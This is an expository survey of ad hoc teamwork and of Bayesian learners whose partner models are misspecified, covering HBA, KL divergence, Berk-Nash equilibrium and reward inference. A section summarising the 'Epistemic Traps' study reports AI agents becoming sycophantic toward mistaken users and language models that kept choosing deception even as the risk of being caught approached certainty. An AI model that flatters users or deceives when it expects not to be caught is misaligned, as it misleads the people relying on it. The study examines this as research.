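# Bounded rationality in models of human and AI teammates, and the assumption that the true partner policy is among those modelled

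## Learning to work with a partner whose policy is unknown

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with partners it has never met, without a chance to agree beforehand on roles, signals or conventions. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduces a software library for the field, gives the examples of robots from different manufacturers working in one warehouse and an assistant agent meeting its human user for the first time. A common approach is to give the agent a set of models of how partners behave and let it work out during the task which one fits. The guarantees for such agents usually assume that one of the models is exactly right, but there is little reason to expect this when partners have limited time, memory and foresight.

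In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the problem as a formal challenge to AI researchers. In their opening example, a cyclist falls and is badly hurt in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers run to help. They share a goal, but they do not all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Each has to find a useful role by watching the others.

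In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) call the agent under the designer's control the learner, and characterise the problem by three assumptions. First, the learner and its partners have not coordinated beforehand. Second, they share an objective, though a partner may have other aims that do not conflict with it. Third, the learner cannot control its partners. It can influence what a partner does next, but only through the partner's existing way of responding. For example, a footballer in a pick-up game can pass to a stranger and see what happens, but cannot dictate how the stranger plays.

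### Policies and best responses

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation may include only what the agent currently observes, or it may include the full history of the interaction. "Play A with probability 0.7" is a policy, and so is "play A until the other player fails to cooperate twice, then always play B".

Li and Han (2024), in *Efficient Collaboration with Unknown Agents*, set out the two-player case in a form that will do for most of what follows. Write $\mu$ for the learner's policy and $\pi$ for the partner's. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and $V(\mu,\pi)$ is the total reward the pair can expect from it. A best response to $\pi$ is a learner policy that makes $V(\mu,\pi)$ as large as possible, and the value it reaches is

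$$V^*(\pi)=\max_{\mu} V(\mu,\pi).$$

If the learner knew $\pi$, it could treat the partner as part of the environment, and finding a best response would be an ordinary planning problem. Even then, exact best responses are generally infeasible to compute in large games, and *JaxAHT* has to estimate them, mostly by training an agent against each partner separately. The difficulty specific to ad hoc teamwork is that the learner does not know $\pi$. For a partner with a fixed strategy, Stone and colleagues advise learning the strategy and playing the best response to it.

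### Partners with limited powers

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic reason not to predict a partner's behaviour by assuming perfect rationality. Economic theory had assumed that an agent can rank every possible outcome and compute which action leads to the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replied that there was no evidence that people do, or can, perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed studying behaviour that fits the information and computing power people actually have, an idea he named "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. In one of his examples, a house seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer that beats it, which is called satisficing. Simon also tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side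 allow roughly $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but by looking only for clearly won positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines. A partner who chooses in this way may play well, but nobody can deduce the partner's policy from the rules of the game, because it depends on where the search stopped and what counted as good enough. AI partners are limited too. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on current language models are often short-sighted in how they explore one another's behaviour, and coordinate worse as a result.

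### Types and Bayes' rule

The learner therefore has to guess how its partner behaves and check those guesses against play. A type is one complete hypothesis about the partner's behaviour, and the hypothesis set $H$ contains every type the learner considers possible. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each of the partner's actions. The program can work in any way that yields a probability for every action after every history. It can, for example, learn, retaliate for past actions or change its behaviour after the tenth round.

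An expert can write the partner types by hand, a program can generate them from the task description, or a designer can extract them from records of past play. Mirsky and colleagues mention one project that took its types from an assignment given to a large class of students. The learner also needs a prior, which gives each type a weight before play begins. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes the fair criticism that researchers focus on creating a diverse pool of partners and often neglect the prior over them.

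Once play starts, Bayes' rule updates the weights. Let $P(\theta)$ be the prior weight of type $\theta$, let $a_\tau$ be the action the partner took at step $\tau$, and let $\theta(a_\tau\mid h_\tau)$ be the probability that the type gave to that action after the history $h_\tau$. After $t$ steps the weight of the type is

$$w_t(\theta)=\frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\theta(a_\tau\mid h_\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'\in H}P(\theta')\,\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\theta'(a_\tau\mid h_\tau)}.$$

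The numerator is the type's prior probability times the probability of all the actions seen so far if the partner is of that type. The denominator only makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose $H$ contains two types with equal priors, one that always plays A and one that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. If the partner plays A once, the weights move to two thirds and one third, because the first type plays A with probability 1 and the second with probability one half. After five A's in a row, the coin-tosser's product is 1/32, and the always-A type has about 97% of the weight. A single B would then reduce the always-A type's weight to zero, and no later evidence could restore it, since every later product contains the zero.

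In the algorithm that Albrecht and colleagues analyse, the learner then uses the current weights to compute the long-run payoff it expects from each of its actions, as a weighted average over the types. The calculation includes how each action would change the weights later, so the learner will sometimes choose an action because the partner's reply would be informative, without a separate instruction to explore. They point out that this depends on the partner's true type being in the set.

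Under that condition, the learner's predictions of the partner's future play come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities if the partner keeps to one type throughout, that type is in $H$, and every type starts with a positive weight. Albrecht and colleagues adapted this theorem from a 1993 result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

However, the learner may never find out which type of partner it has. Suppose there are two possible types, with equal priors. Both cooperate as long as the learner does, but a defection makes the first type switch to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. If the partner switches after the learner's first defection, the weights become five to one in favour of the second type. They never change again, because both types now always defect. This hardly matters to the learner, since its predictions are now correct.

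### Regret, and the assumption behind the guarantees

To judge a learner one needs a standard, and raw reward is a poor one: a low score may only mean that the partner was weak. Regret gets around this by comparing the learner with the best that anyone could have done alongside the same partner. If the true partner policy is $\pi^*$ and the learner uses policy $\mu_k$ in episode $k$, its regret over $K$ episodes, in the definition of Li and Han, is

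$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[V^*(\pi^*)-V(\mu_k,\pi^*)\bigr].$$

Each term is the learner's loss in one episode from not playing a best response. Some early loss is unavoidable because the learner has to find out whom it is playing with. The usual requirement is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $K$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. A learner that settles on the wrong response and loses a little in every episode has linear regret, however small the loss.

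Li and Han distinguish two sets of partner policies. One is the set the partner really comes from, which the learner does not know. The other is $H$, which only approximates it. They ask for sublinear regret against every partner in the real set. The algorithm they offer as an example comes with its guarantee when $H$ contains the true partner policy, and in their experiments they drew the true partner from $H$. (They also use "type" in a narrower sense, for a group of policies with the same best response and the same best value. Their main result is that the algorithm's regret depends on the number of such groups and not on the number of policies in $H$, so a designer need not prune near-duplicates.)

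The assumption that the true policy is among those modelled is called realizability:

$$\pi^*\in H.$$

For a Bayesian learner, realizability also means that the true policy has some prior weight, however little. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth". Albrecht and colleagues state it as their first assumption before proving that beliefs converge, and drop it in later parts of the same paper. According to Mirsky and colleagues, methods that rely on types share the premise that any new teammate behaves as one of the types specifies. Misspecification means that no policy in $H$ is the true one. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that assuming realizability can be inconsistent in games where two players each try to predict and outguess the other. In ordinary machine learning, the assumption may be unrealistic, but one can usually make it without contradiction.

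Machine learning has a standard way to do without it. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the set classifies all the data perfectly, and the algorithm can aim for an error near zero. In the agnostic setting the data may come from anywhere, and the algorithm has to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) writes the requirement as

$$\mathrm{er}(h)\le \mathrm{er}(h^*)+\varepsilon,$$

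where $h$ is the hypothesis the algorithm returns, $h^*$ is the member of the set with the lowest error, $\mathrm{er}$ is the error rate on new data and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the idea to David Haussler in 1992, who was answering the criticism that realizability is too restrictive for real data. The price is that the promise becomes relative. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, nearly perfect prediction may be impossible in this setting, so the best concept in the class becomes the benchmark.

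In ad hoc teamwork the corresponding benchmark is the best the learner could have done by picking one type from $H$ and playing the best response to it throughout. Write $\mathrm{BR}(\theta)$ for that response. Agnostic regret replaces $V^*(\pi^*)$ in the sum above with

$$\max_{\theta\in H} V(\mathrm{BR}(\theta),\pi^*).$$

This cannot exceed $V^*(\pi^*)$, and it may be much lower when $H$ is poor. A learner could then have zero agnostic regret and still serve its partner poorly.

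Bayes' rule limits how much worse a learner can predict than any of its modelled types, even when the partner matches none of them. Suppose the learner's loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the partner's action. Its prediction is a weighted mixture of its types' predictions, so it gives any sequence of actions at least $P(\theta)$ times the probability that type $\theta$ gives it. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of type $\theta$ by at most $-\log P(\theta)$. With ten equally weighted types, this bound is about 2.3 in natural logarithms, however long the interaction lasts. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the guarantee covers only predictions. For the idealised Bayesian agent they discuss, the existing proofs that its actions are optimal all assume realizability.

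### Why a finite set leaves out almost every policy

Making $H$ larger does not ensure realizability if $H$ remains finite. In a repeated game with two actions, cooperate and defect, Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, describe a player who remembers only the last round by four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Each probability can take any value from 0 to 1, so the possible policies form a four-dimensional cube. A finite $H$ contains only isolated points in this cube, which have no volume. If a partner's four probabilities come from any smooth distribution over the cube, the chance that they exactly match a policy in $H$ is therefore zero, however many policies $H$ contains.

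Memory makes the space of possible policies even larger. Describing the policy of a player who remembers two rounds takes 16 numbers, and remembering three rounds raises that to 64. If the player can respond to the whole history, the description needs a new set of numbers every round.

Restricting attention to deterministic policies, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, makes the number of policies finite but still too large to manage as memory grows. There are 16 such policies with one round of memory, 65,536 with two, and more than $10^{19}$ with three. The restriction also does not suit a boundedly rational partner. Park and colleagues observe that a player who intends to follow a deterministic rule but slips with probability $\varepsilon$ cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$ or $1-\varepsilon$. A list of all 16 error-free rules therefore omits every such player.

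The partner's true policy can be missing from the list without causing serious harm. For most purposes, a partner who plays A 89% of the time can be treated as the listed partner who plays it 90% of the time. The harm depends on the payoffs as well as on the size of the gap between the true policy and the closest one listed. A constructed example, small enough to work by hand, will illustrate this.

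Two players, the learner and a partner, each pick A or B in every round without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Learner plays B** | 0 | 2 |

The learner knows these payoffs and has two types in its hypothesis set, with equal prior weights. One type plays A 90% of the time and the other 10%, both independently of past play. The real partner also ignores past play but plays A 60% of the time, so realizability is false.

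Researchers have responded to this problem in four ways. Some keep a short list of types and check during play whether any still fits the partner's behaviour. Others build the partner's errors into the model, so that a type describes someone who tends to choose the better action but sometimes doesn't. A more ambitious approach is to choose a finite set of policies such that every policy in some infinite class is close to one in the set. Finally, some researchers no longer require a true model and look for guarantees that can be proved without one.

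## What goes wrong when the partner is not among the modelled policies

If every type in the hypothesis set is wrong, Bayes' rule still divides all of the learner's belief among them. With more evidence, the learner usually becomes certain of whichever type predicts the partner best, although that type is false. In the A/B game, believing in this type also leads the learner to choose the worse action, so it plays worse after learning than before.

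### Certainty about a false type

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another. Suppose the partner takes action $a$ with probability $\pi^*(a)$, whatever happened earlier, and type $\theta$ gives that action probability $\theta(a)$. The divergence of the type from the partner is

$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,\theta)=\sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\theta(a)}.$$

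This is the extra logarithmic loss per action, on average, from predicting with $\theta$ instead of the true policy. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. In the A/B game the real partner plays A 60% of the time. For the type that plays A 90% of the time, the divergence is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx 0.311,$$

and for the type that plays A 10% of the time it is

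$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9}\approx 0.751.$$

The 0.9 type is therefore the closer of the two. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, show with a short calculation why the closer type wins. Rewriting Bayes' rule for two types gives odds that depend on the average difference between their logarithmic losses, and over many rounds that average approaches the difference between their divergences. After $t$ rounds the odds are roughly

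$$\frac{w_t(\theta_1)}{w_t(\theta_2)}\approx\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}\,\exp\Bigl\{t\,\bigl[D(\pi^*\|\theta_2)-D(\pi^*\|\theta_1)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

If $\theta_1$ is closer to the truth, the exponent grows with $t$, so the odds in its favour grow exponentially even if $\theta_1$ is false.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the learner's belief ends up on a limited set of hypotheses even when all of them are false. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this to very large families of hypotheses and showed that belief gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

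When the model is correct, Berk's set contains only the true value. When it is incorrect, the set may contain several hypotheses, and belief need not settle on one of them. This happens in the A/B game when the partner chooses by tossing a fair coin. Both types are then equally far from the truth, at 0.511, and the odds between them rise and fall with the difference between the number of A's and B's so far. The learner becomes almost sure of one type, then later of the other, and keeps switching forever.

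### The A/B game, round by round

With the real partner, who plays A 60% of the time, the odds settle on the 0.9 type. Each A multiplies the odds for that type by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each B divides them by 9. After a typical run of 20 rounds, with 12 A's and 8 B's, the odds are $9^{12-8}=9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, which gives the 0.9 type a weight of about 99.98%.

The learner earns 1 when both play A and 2 when both play B, so A is the better choice only if the partner plays A more than two thirds of the time. At the start, the learner's two types together predict A half the time, so it plays B. This is correct, because against the real partner B earns 0.8 a round on average and A earns 0.6. But once the partner has played A more often than B, the learner gives the 0.9 type a weight of at least 90%, predicts A at least 82% of the time, and switches to A. It returns to B only when the partner has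 played B as often as A. Because the partner favours A, this soon stops happening. On average, the learner plays B in only 15 rounds in total, however long the game lasts.

In all other rounds the learner loses 0.2 compared with the best response. This loss never shrinks, so regret grows linearly and reaches about 197 points over 1,000 rounds. The learner also fails the easier agnostic benchmark, since responding to the 0.1 type from the start would have earned 0.8 a round. Yet the guarantee about predictions still holds, with a bound here of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

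The type that best predicts the partner may not lead to the best action, because KL divergence measures errors in the probabilities without accounting for payoffs. The partner plays A 60% of the time, so the type that plays A with probability 0.9 is off by 0.3 and the type that plays it with probability 0.1 is off by 0.5. But the best action depends only on whether the partner's probability of playing A is above or below two thirds, and only the 0.1 type is on the correct side. More data of the same kind will not help, because Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another. The learner would need a separate test to detect that it expects A 90% of the time but sees it only 60% of the time.

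### Types ruled out for good

If a type gives zero probability to an action that the partner sometimes takes, its KL divergence from the partner's policy is infinite, and seeing that action once rules the type out permanently. Albrecht and colleagues describe a case where this eliminates every type. The learner's two types are "always A" and "always B", but the partner picks A or B at random in each round. Once the learner has seen both actions, both types have zero weight. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero, so the learner can no longer make any prediction.

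Losing only one of two types can be just as bad. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which may succeed or fail. The first really succeeds a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time. The agent considers two hypotheses:

| | First action succeeds | Second action succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Hypothesis 1** | never | 3/4 |
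| **Hypothesis 2** | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A single success with the first action rules out hypothesis 1. If the payoffs make the second action best under hypothesis 2, the agent then keeps choosing it. The second action succeeds three quarters of the time, as hypothesis 1 predicted, but the agent remains certain that the rate is one quarter. Esponda and Pouzo avoid such cases by assuming that, for any hypothesis that rules out a possible event, the set also contains very similar hypotheses that allow it. A designer with a short list of types can get much the same protection by giving every action at least a small probability under every type.

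### When the learner's choices decide what it sees

In the A/B game, the learner sees the partner's action whichever action it takes. In many other tasks, it can find out how the partner would respond to an action only by taking that action. A footballer who never passes to a teammate does not learn how well that teammate shoots. In such tasks, a wrong model can lead the learner to make choices that keep producing evidence for that model.

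Esponda and Pouzo's equilibrium concept describes where this process can come to rest. Write $\mu(x)$ for the probability that the learner takes action $x$, $Q(\cdot\mid x)$ for the true distribution of what it observes afterwards, and $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. In the simplest version, the misfit of the hypothesis is

$$K(\mu,\theta)=\sum_x \mu(x)\,D\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

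$K(\mu,\theta)$ weights each action by how often the learner takes it, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about an action the learner never takes without increasing $K$. A policy $\mu$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given some belief that puts weight only on hypotheses with the smallest $K(\mu,\theta)$. If several players are learning, this must hold for each of them. Unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the beliefs need not be correct, only the best available.

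Esponda and Pouzo proved that if Bayesian learners settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random variations to the payoffs. Behaviour does not always settle, as Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*.

In one of their examples, based on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor watches a student perform, offers praise or criticism, and watches a second performance. Both performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus some effect of the feedback, plus noise. This ignores regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary performance to follow an unusually good or bad one.

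Suppose the instructor starts out honestly, praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. Students improve by about 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and decline by the same amount after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and begins to criticise some good performances too. Lying damages the instructor's reputation, and bigger lies damage it more, which limits how far this goes. If the reputational penalty is twice the performance's distance from the average, the instructor criticises everything below a cutoff of about 0.88 standard deviations above average. This covers 81% of performances, whereas honest feedback would criticise only half. Praise now follows only excellent performances, and students decline by 1.4 standard deviations after it, so praise looks even more harmful than it did at the start.

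Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same idea to AI agents that learn from people's approval. They ask when an agent will be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users who are wrong. In their model, the agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, then sees whether the user approves. The agent assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability $\theta$, correcting wins it with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent a user who tends to approve of both.

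Suppose that correcting really wins approval 90% of the time and agreeing 60% of the time. An agent that always agrees will estimate $\theta$ at 0.6, infer that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, and go on agreeing. An agent that always corrects will estimate $\theta$ at 0.1 and go on correcting. Both are Berk–Nash equilibria, though an agent with a correct model would always choose to correct. If the agent agrees in a share $s$ of its responses, its best-fitting estimate is

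$$\theta = 0.6\,s+0.1\,(1-s),$$

which exceeds one half when $s$ is above 80%. Whether the agent ends up honest therefore depends on its early habits. In this model, honesty is the only behaviour that can last if correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing less than half. If both win approval less than half the time, whichever action the agent has been taking looks worse than the other, and it keeps alternating.

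Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They varied the two approval rates and showed each model its ten most recent choices and rewards. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicts it, and they switched most often when both approval rates were low. When both rates were high, the results varied widely from run to run. These findings fit the theory but are weak evidence that the models held this particular false belief, because an agent that repeats a choice after approval and changes it after disapproval would behave in much the same way.

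In a second experiment, the models could be honest for a reward of 10, or deceive and gain 100 if undetected but lose 100 if caught. Deception has the higher expected reward only if the risk of detection is below 45%. If the evidence points to a risk above 10%, a Bayesian agent that considers only risks between 0 and 10% will raise its estimate to 10% and no further. Xu and colleagues prompted models to hold such optimistic beliefs, and these models kept deceiving almost every time, even as the real risk approached 100%. However, the models may have treated the prompt as an instruction, so it is hard to say how much of this behaviour came from a failure to learn.

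### Inferring a partner's goals from a wrong model

A learner may also try to infer its partner's goal, so that it can help in situations where it has never seen the partner act. The usual method is to assume a model of how people with a given goal behave, then find the goal that makes the observed actions most likely. If the model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model has to be. They first proved that even a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. For any assumed model, any finite record of behaviour and any task with continuous actions (such as choosing a steering angle), there is a true policy as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every goal, that makes the squared error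 in the inferred goal more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action in the proof is the one the person was most likely to take, so the error is not due to unlucky data.

The proof relies on a contrived person who behaves as the model assumes except under one extreme goal, which makes actions in a tiny interval around the observed one enormously more likely. If the interval is narrow enough, the change hardly affects the KL divergence. But the observed action is now overwhelming evidence for the extreme goal, and a learner using the ordinary model will miss it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to have a bias that falls on exactly the actions in the record.

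Their second result rules out such people. Let $g^*$ be the numbers that describe the person's true goal, $\hat g$ the learner's estimate, and $\hat\pi$ the assumed model of behaviour. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\bigr],$$

where the average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person actually encounters. The result requires strong log-concavity: as a function of the goal, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

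A better model of behaviour lowers the maximum error, but the bound applies to the squared error, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the maximum error only by a factor of 10. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, and these bounds can be very loose. Suppose a task has five actions and rewards no larger than 1, and the model assumes that people discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the real person uses 0.9. The bound on the divergence is then 900, whereas both divergences in the A/B game were below 1.

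In Hong and colleagues' simulations, however, a small divergence between the learner's model and the person's policy went with a small error in the inferred goal in every case. Some simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray in a grid of hazards. Others misjudged the engine power in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, or were still learning to play it. Ten real people then played a simplified Lunar Lander, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten players' pooled records, and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this policy, its estimate of the goal improved steadily. This is encouraging, but they were moving the model straight towards a known answer, which a designer working with a new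 partner does not have.

Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments even a small error in the reward can make a large difference to performance, so they give no bound on how well the learner will do afterwards.

### When a wrong model is harmless, or pays

A wrong type does no harm if its errors do not change which action is best. In the A/B game, a learner with the same two wrong types settles on the wrong action only if the partner plays A between half and two thirds of the time. Against a partner who plays A 70% of the time, the learner again becomes certain of the 0.9 type and plays A, but this time A is the best response.

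Esponda and Pouzo give an economic example. A worker faces a progressive tax, under which each extra dollar of income is taxed at a higher rate, but wrongly believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. If the worker fits the tax bills with a straight line that need not pass through zero, its slope will match the average marginal rate around the worker's own income, provided that random variation in income follows a bell curve. The worker then chooses exactly the right amount of effort, because that choice depends only on the marginal rate. If the worker instead assumes, also wrongly, that tax is a fixed share of income, the estimate will be the average tax rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and the worker will work too hard.

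For tasks that end when the team succeeds, Albrecht and colleagues give a similar pair of cases. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the learner has to match the partner's move once. Suppose one of the learner's types always goes right and the other repeats the pattern left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so the learner succeeds by that move whichever type it believes. If the learner's only type alternates starting with right, the learner always chooses the opposite of the partner's move and never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if it can keep the learner in situations like this, where the learner believes its actions will complete the task but only different actions would.

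A player with a wrong model can even earn more than one with a correct model when other players respond to their behaviour. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies a population in which people with different models play a game in pairs and learn from the results. One of the most successful errors resembles an illusion of control, in which players believe that the outcome depends only on their own strategy. These players do not adjust to their opponents, so rational opponents adjust to them. In each game, the players with this error end up using the strategy that would have been best to commit to in advance.

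A wrong model can give a player an advantage over one with a correct model only if opponents can recognise which kind of player they face and adjust to it, and if there is some game in which a player with a correct model earns less than the best commitment would. The advantage may also depend on how common the wrong model is. He and Libgober show that a wrong model can lose while it is rare and win once it is common, because players who hold it learn different things from playing one another.

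A stranger in an ad hoc team usually cannot tell what model the learner holds and can only observe its behaviour. Suppose two players in the A/B game are both used to playing A, for 1 point each. A learner that predicts its partner correctly will keep playing A. One that wrongly expects B will play B and earn nothing at first, but if the partner switches to B, they will both earn 2. If the partner never switches, the learner will earn 1 point less in every round than it would have by playing A.

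## First view: keep a short list of partner types and check it against play

The main argument for a short list of types is speed. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, observe that general methods for learning alongside other agents often need thousands of trials even in the simplest tasks, whereas a user interface should adapt to its user within minutes. They illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors against a stranger. Experience suggests a few policies the stranger might follow, such as copying the opponent's previous move or playing whatever would have beaten it. Suppose the list contains only these two and the learner opens with rock. A copier will play rock next and the other type will play paper, so the learner can tell them apart after one more move and win every round after that.

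A short list includes only a few of the infinitely many possible behaviours. But each type is a complete program for playing the game, so the learner can plan for situations that have not yet come up.

### Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and colleagues describe the setting as a stochastic Bayesian game. In each state, all players choose actions, which determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. The game ends when it reaches certain states. A type distribution assigns each partner a type. The distribution is pure if every partner keeps one type throughout, and mixed if partners may draw new types at each step, which can represent a person who switches between several simple ways of playing. The learner does not know this distribution, but it knows the rest of the game and sees every state and action.

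The algorithm outlined earlier is their Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games, and Richard Bellman's equation is the standard tool for planning over time. HBA begins each round by updating the weights of its types, normally by Bayes' rule. It then works out what each of its own actions is worth. Take a game with one partner and a single state. Let $w_h(\theta)$ be the weight of type $\theta$ after history $h$, $u(a,b)$ the learner's payoff when it plays $a$ and the partner plays $b$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of action $a$ is

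$$E(a\mid h)=\sum_{\theta\in H} w_h(\theta)\sum_b \theta(b\mid h)\Bigl[u(a,b)+\gamma\max_{a'}E(a'\mid h,a,b)\Bigr].$$

Finally, HBA plays the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

The value of an action now depends on the values of the actions available next round, so $E$ appears on both sides. In effect, the learner builds a tree of all the ways the game could continue and weights each branch by its probability under the learner's beliefs. Further down the tree, it uses the beliefs it would hold after seeing the partner's reply. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first appeared in 2014) had kept the beliefs at their current values throughout the tree, so that version ignores the value of the information an action would reveal. With two actions per player, looking ten rounds ahead produces more than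 a million branches, so practical versions limit the depth or sample a small part of the tree.

The convergence theorem mentioned earlier, which extends Kalai and Lehrer's, covers whole futures and not just the next move. For any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a time after which

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\mathrm{HBA}}(f\mid h)\;\le\;P_{\mathrm{true}}(f\mid h)\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,P_{\mathrm{HBA}}(f\mid h)$$

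for every future $f$ that can really follow history $h$. Albrecht and colleagues call the requirement that the true types be on the list Assumption 1. If $\Theta^+$ is the set of types the partner may really have, then

$$\Theta^+\subseteq H.$$

For a partner with one fixed type, this is realizability. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes or guarantee that the learner will identify the type.

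### Partners who change type

Even when Assumption 1 holds, Bayes' rule can fail if the partner switches types. The partner who picks A or B at random could equally be switching between "always A" and "always B". Both true types are then on the list, but the partner's play rules out each of them, leaving the learner unable to predict anything.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the partner's actions, whereas the sum posterior adds them:

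$$w_t(\theta)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\theta(a_\tau\mid h_\tau).$$

Against the switching partner, "always A" scores a point for every A and "always B" a point for every B, so the weights approach one half each, which is correct. But the sum posterior can go wrong where Bayes' rule succeeds. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the learner's types are "always A" and a fair coin. After $t$ rounds the sums are $t$ and $t/2$, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 for every $t$, although the correct weights are 1 and 0. Bayes' rule would halve the coin's weight relative to "always A" every round.

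Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution if, in the long run, no two types choose the same action and none randomises. They argue that agents who explore at first often become deterministic later, and that designers should avoid similar types anyway because such types waste computation. Neither argument helps much with a boundedly rational partner who keeps making occasional slips.

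The sum posterior happens to lead the learner to the right action in the A/B game. The weights settle at 0.58 for the 0.9 type and 0.42 for the other, so the learner predicts that the partner will play A about 56% of the time and plays B. But changing the update only moves the range of partners the learner misjudges. If the partner plays A with a probability between two thirds and about 0.76, the learner still plays B when A would be better, whereas Bayes' rule leads to the right action.

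Having several partners adds a difficulty, because their types may be correlated. If two partners never have the same type, separate weights for each partner cannot express that. Albrecht and colleagues offer a correlated posterior, which weights whole combinations of types. For three partners with ten possible types each, this requires 1,000 weights instead of 30.

### How much the prior matters

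Researchers usually start with a prior that gives all types equal weight. This seems harmless because a few observations can outweigh the prior. Albrecht and colleagues tested it on all 78 distinct two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. In 21 of these games, both players prefer the same outcome.

The generated types were of three kinds: leaders and followers that aim at a particular sequence of joint moves, decision trees that react to the opponent's last three moves, and small neural networks that can randomise. HBA always had ten types, the partner's true type and nine random ones. In some games the partner was a generated type and play lasted 100 rounds. In others it was a simple learner that predicted HBA's moves from their past frequencies, and play lasted 10,000 rounds.

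They compared ten priors, most of them computed from payoffs. Under the "utility" prior, for example, a type's weight is proportional to $U(\theta)^{10}$, where $U(\theta)$ is HBA's expected total payoff over the first five rounds if it responds optimally to that type. A type worth 20 points therefore gets about 18 times the weight of a type worth 15.

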